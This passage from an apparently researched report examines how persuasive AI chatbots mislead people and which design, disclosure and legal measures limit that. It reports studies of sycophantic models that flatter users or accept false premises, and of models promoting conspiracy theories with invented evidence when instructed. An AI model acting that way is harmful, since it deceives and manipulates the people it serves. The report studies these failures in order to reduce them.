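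Persuasive AI might also leave the public better informed. It persuades largely by supplying information, and a voter who hears 30 mostly accurate claims about housing may learn more than one who hears a slogan. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research by Luettgau and colleagues in which talking to an AI increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. But that research was about learning, and a chatbot arguing for one side may leave out relevant facts.

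Whether people gain depends on what the chatbot replaces. Campaign leaflets are often selective or misleading too, so an AI that is 80 percent accurate could be better than a bad leaflet but worse than a good newspaper. In the contests with human persuaders, some models were more accurate on average than the humans, while others were far less accurate. Readers could also get more claims than they can sort through. And someone who talks only to the chatbot their own side recommends may learn many true facts but still have a poor idea of the other side's case.

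## Design choices and rules that limit harm

Developers can train a chatbot, instruct it, and inform its users in ways that make it less likely to mislead people. Each of these choices acts on a different cause of persuasion. Most also have a drawback, usually that users approve of the chatbot less or that it becomes less able to persuade people of things that are true.

### Rewarding accuracy instead of approval

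Rewarding a model during training for pleasing users or changing their minds can make it less accurate. Developers can reward accuracy instead, but raters can easily reward agreement without meaning to.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that training on human ratings makes a model more sycophantic when sycophantic replies are more common among its highest-scoring replies than among its replies in general. Suppose a model wrongly agrees with users in 30 percent of all its replies, but in 50 percent of its highest-scoring ones. Training it to write more replies like the highest-scoring ones would push wrong agreement from 30 percent towards 50. Developers could prevent this by lowering the scores of replies that accept a false premise, if they can tell which premises are false.

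Removing sycophantic examples from the training data may not prevent a model from becoming sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined the training of OLMo 3, an open model that learns from pairs of replies written by other "teacher" models. The ratio between the teachers' rates of sycophancy strongly predicted how sycophantic the new model became, even though no single example showed a model giving in to a user. Filtering the examples helped only when the researchers discarded much of the data. Developers may therefore do better to choose less sycophantic teachers.

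Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, instead split the reward used in training into five parts, including resistance to pressure, consistency and factual correctness. Sycophancy fell in all five models they trained. It also fell by up to 17 points on a type of test the training had not covered, in which the user hints at an answer.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model not to give in may also make it worse at changing its answer for good reasons. Mohsin and colleagues try to avoid this by defining ignoring pressure and responding to evidence as separate goals. The model should keep its answer if a resident merely insists that the bus lanes have slowed traffic, but reconsider if he produces journey times recorded after the roadworks.

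The commercial cost may be larger. People trusted the objective version of GPT-5.4-mini less than the ordinary one, so a company that makes its assistant more candid could lose users to a competitor that doesn't.

### Whether warmer models make more errors

Developers also choose how friendly a model sounds. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether this affects a model's answers. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and asked the models questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

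Training models to be warmer raised their share of wrong answers by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the averages for the four sets of questions ranged from 4.9 to 8.6. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

To test whether the extra training itself caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better, which suggests that warmth caused the errors.

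Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same collection, using either ChatGPT's original replies or warm rewrites of them. Averaging their results across the three models gives almost the same loss for both sets of replies.

| Change in correct answers | Original replies | Warm replies |
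|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −7.0 pp | −5.7 pp |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | −7.0 pp | −6.7 pp |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −5.0 pp | −5.3 pp |

Both teams may be right about their own models. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison on larger models than the other team did, with about a tenth as many conversations. Training a small model on many replies from an older chatbot could damage it enough to hide any effect of tone. Ibrahim and colleagues also acknowledge that the cold replies may have differed from the warm ones in more than warmth.

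Matching the tone to the task looks more promising than making a model warm or cold throughout. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every answer, its score on trivia fell from 73 to 62 percent. Telling it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts avoided this loss. But no instruction made much difference to sycophancy. Even with the best instruction, GPT-4o-mini gave the sycophantic answer 89 percent of the time on a forced-choice test.

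Training a model to use a different tone for each kind of task did only a little better. A small Llama model trained this way resisted the user's view in 9.6 percent of answers, up from 3.7 percent.

But a personality doesn't have to make a model sycophantic. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found that most models were less sycophantic with a persona than without one, although more agreeable personas were more sycophantic in 9 of 13 models. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but nobody has yet shown that this keeps a model both warm and honest.

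### Checking what the model claims

An instruction to argue truthfully targets false claims and takes almost no effort to add. It made the AI less effective at promoting conspiracy beliefs without making it less effective at debunking them, so it is probably the best-supported choice on this list for a developer who wants accuracy.

Claim checking should catch some of the remaining errors, but it can't catch true statements used to mislead. In the experiment with the accuracy instruction, an automated fact-checker scored the debunking chatbot's claims 91 out of 100 on average and the promoting chatbot's claims 90, according to *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, so a filter that blocked inaccurate sentences would not have stopped either chatbot.

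A better check would examine the whole answer and identify the missing fact that would most change the reader's mind. For the chemtrails argument built from true statements, that fact would be that the trails are mostly ice. A second model could look for such omissions, although it might miss the same facts as the first.

Besides adding delay, checking can remove true claims. The conversations in these experiments contained about 40 claims each. If all of them were true and a checker wrongly rejected 5 percent of true claims, it would remove about two from each conversation.

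### Disclosing the aim and the sponsor

Telling people that they are talking to an AI respects their right to know, but the labelling experiments suggest that it protects them only a little from persuasion. Disclosing the chatbot's aim is meant to counter the impression that it is neutral, but in *Just the Facts* this made no clear difference to how much it persuaded people. An honest debunker can therefore announce its aim and still be effective, but a dishonest persuader may also keep most of its effect if it does the same.

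Telling people whose interests a chatbot serves seems to protect them somewhat more, judging by the warnings about ChatGPT's political bias. A useful notice would therefore name the interest, for example "The council pays for this chatbot and wants to keep the bus lanes." It should appear before the conversation so that users can decide how to read the answers.

Sponsor labels are a weaker remedy for biased advice. In the book experiment, they did not clearly stop people from choosing sponsored books. Keeping sponsors from influencing the answer and showing their adverts separately would be more effective, but the company would give up most of the extra sales that make a sponsored chatbot attractive.

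### Shorter answers, other views and past errors

Shorter answers limit the number of claims. Severe limits on speed and length eliminated the AI's lead over expert debaters, but *Just the Facts* found that roughly halving the length of replies did not weaken debunking. A modest limit may do little against manipulation, while a strict one would annoy users who want a full explanation. Short answers are not obviously more accurate either, since Ibrahim and colleagues found slightly fewer errors in longer replies.

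A chatbot can also prompt users to consider the other side, for example by ending each answer with the best evidence against it. This addresses the one-sided selection of evidence, but users may like the chatbot less, since people in Rathje's experiments preferred chatbots that validated their views. On factual questions, the chatbot should also state how strong the opposing evidence is, or it will create false balance.

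Feedback on past errors can reduce misplaced trust. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to discount a bad adviser only when they saw the correct answers. A service could similarly tell users when an earlier answer turns out to be wrong, or show how often it errs on similar questions. It would have to keep records of what it told people, which raises privacy problems. Feedback can also backfire when a good track record makes a later falsehood more believable.

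### A debunker that disagrees openly

A debunking chatbot can be polite without pretending to agree. Suppose a resident tells a library's chatbot that the council built the bus lanes under a secret deal to make money from fines. He points out that the cameras brought in £1.2 million last year and the council blacked out part of its contract with the camera company.

The chatbot starts by stating its purpose. "I'm an AI that the city library runs to examine claims like this one. I think it's probably wrong, and I'll try to show you why. You can stop whenever you like." It then checks that it has understood him. "Your case is that the fines are large and that the council is hiding something in the contract. Is that fair?" He says it is.

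"You're right about both facts," the chatbot replies, "but they don't show that the council built the lanes for the money. It sent warnings instead of fines for the first six months, which lost it income. The lanes and cameras have also cost more than the fines have brought in. Both points are on page 12 of the auditor's report, and here is the link."

The resident answers that the chatbot believes whatever officials write. The chatbot replies without flattering him or backing down: "The auditor is independent of the council, but you don't have to rely on the auditor either. You can request the hidden part of the contract under freedom of information law. If the contract pays the company more for each fine, that would support your case."

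Real participants have made objections like his. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on transcripts of the 2024 debunking experiment, in which some people dismissed the chatbot as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another trusted official government sources less than the chatbot did. Citing more official sources probably would not have helped, but a way to check the claim independently might have.

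Most of the persuasion in this exchange would probably come from the facts. No experiment has isolated the effect of conceding a point or restating someone's case fairly. Both are still worthwhile because they show the resident exactly where he disagrees with the chatbot and give him a chance to correct it.

He has also agreed to the conversation, since the chatbot announced its aim before arguing. An AI account that replies uninvited to his posts would not have his consent. Wardle and colleagues also warn that debunking may strengthen the beliefs of people who resist it, and that researchers may expose personal details when they store or publish large numbers of transcripts. Users should therefore know whether anyone keeps the conversation, and be able to delete it.

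The hardest question is who decides that a theory is false. About 1 percent of participants in the 2024 experiments named a conspiracy that had really happened. At that rate, a public debunking chatbot with 100,000 visitors would argue against the truth in about 1,000 conversations. Its operators could reduce this risk by letting the model concede the whole theory, not only single facts, when the evidence supports it. They could also publish its instructions and let outsiders challenge its answers. An organisation with a stake in the dispute, such as the council in this example, is a poor choice to run the chatbot.

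Even a well-run debunker should keep to factual questions, such as whether a secret deal existed, and leave questions of values to residents.

### What the law requires

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that secretly promotes sponsored books may well be deceptive, but buying a disappointing novel would hardly count as significant harm. The ban would be much easier to apply if the chatbot used the same tactics to sell a bad pension.

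The Act's disclosure duty is broader but requires less. From 2 August 2026, providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty doesn't require them to disclose the chatbot's aim or sponsor. Separate EU rules on consumer protection and political advertising require sponsors to identify themselves, though regulators still have to work out how those rules apply to conversations with a chatbot.

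A chatbot that a campaign builds to win votes will face stricter duties, because the Act classes systems intended to influence voting as high-risk. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that amendments in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

In the United States, a 2019 California law comes closest to regulating persuasion by chatbots. It forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A bot that discloses that it is a bot complies with the law, even if its arguments are misleading.

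Newer state laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with attachment and self-harm. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Operators must also tell users at the start, and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, that they are not talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice when a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, and a reminder every three hours for users known to be minors.

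These laws may help people who spend whole evenings with a companion. They would do little about the persuasion measured in experiments, which typically took only minutes, too short for the three-hour reminder to appear. A campaign's chatbot would also usually fall outside California's definition of a companion, which covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations.

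### What the developers promise

In its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of its most serious risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. The highest risk level was for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. OpenAI did so because it held that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI must still deal with its own part of the problem, even though a wider response from society is also needed.

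OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet European and Californian rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and gives election interference as an example. It sets levels of danger for the other three risks but none for manipulation, and calls its approach "exploratory". Such levels are hard to set for manipulation partly because the framework describes severe harm in terms such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. A slight slant in millions of answers could do serious damage without causing such an incident.

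OpenAI prefers to monitor influence operations after release instead of testing models for manipulation beforehand. This is partly justified, because the damage depends heavily on how many people an operation reaches, which no laboratory test can measure. But some useful tests are possible before release. For example, a developer could easily measure how readily a model promotes a theory when told to, which differed greatly between models in the conspiracy experiments.

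In September 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, went further in its written policy by introducing a critical capability level for manipulation, a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. The definition, quoted in iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours in identified high stakes contexts". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still lists manipulation as a risk and requires the company to assess a new frontier model's capabilities before its first general release.

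When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, the framework lets it consider whether competitors already offer similar models with few safeguards. If every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard. The 2026 version adds earlier warning levels for some risks, but not for manipulation.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still called the manipulation threshold exploratory. It also described experiments that compare a model explicitly told to steer people with one given no such instruction, and with a control group that uses no AI. The experiments measure both how well a model manipulates people and how readily it attempts to, because a skilled model that rarely attempts manipulation needs different safeguards from an unskilled one that often does.

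Anthropic, which makes Claude, has relied more on guidelines for the model's behaviour. It left persuasion out of the commitments in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy because it thought the risk was not yet well enough understood. Under the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, the model should influence people through evidence and sound argument, not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should treat that as a warning sign. Claude may still argue one side when a user asks.

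The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told models not to pursue an agenda of their own or flatter users. It also ruled out political manipulation that exploits the traits of a particular person or group, but allowed persuasive political writing for a general audience. Ruling out targeted manipulation protects people's privacy and dignity, but it may do little to limit persuasion, since personal information added very little to persuasiveness in the 2025 experiments.

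Written principles also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always promoted a conspiracy theory when researchers told it to and allowed it to invent evidence. An ordinary user's question wouldn't include such instructions, but a business that builds a chatbot on Claude can write them, and its users normally wouldn't see them.
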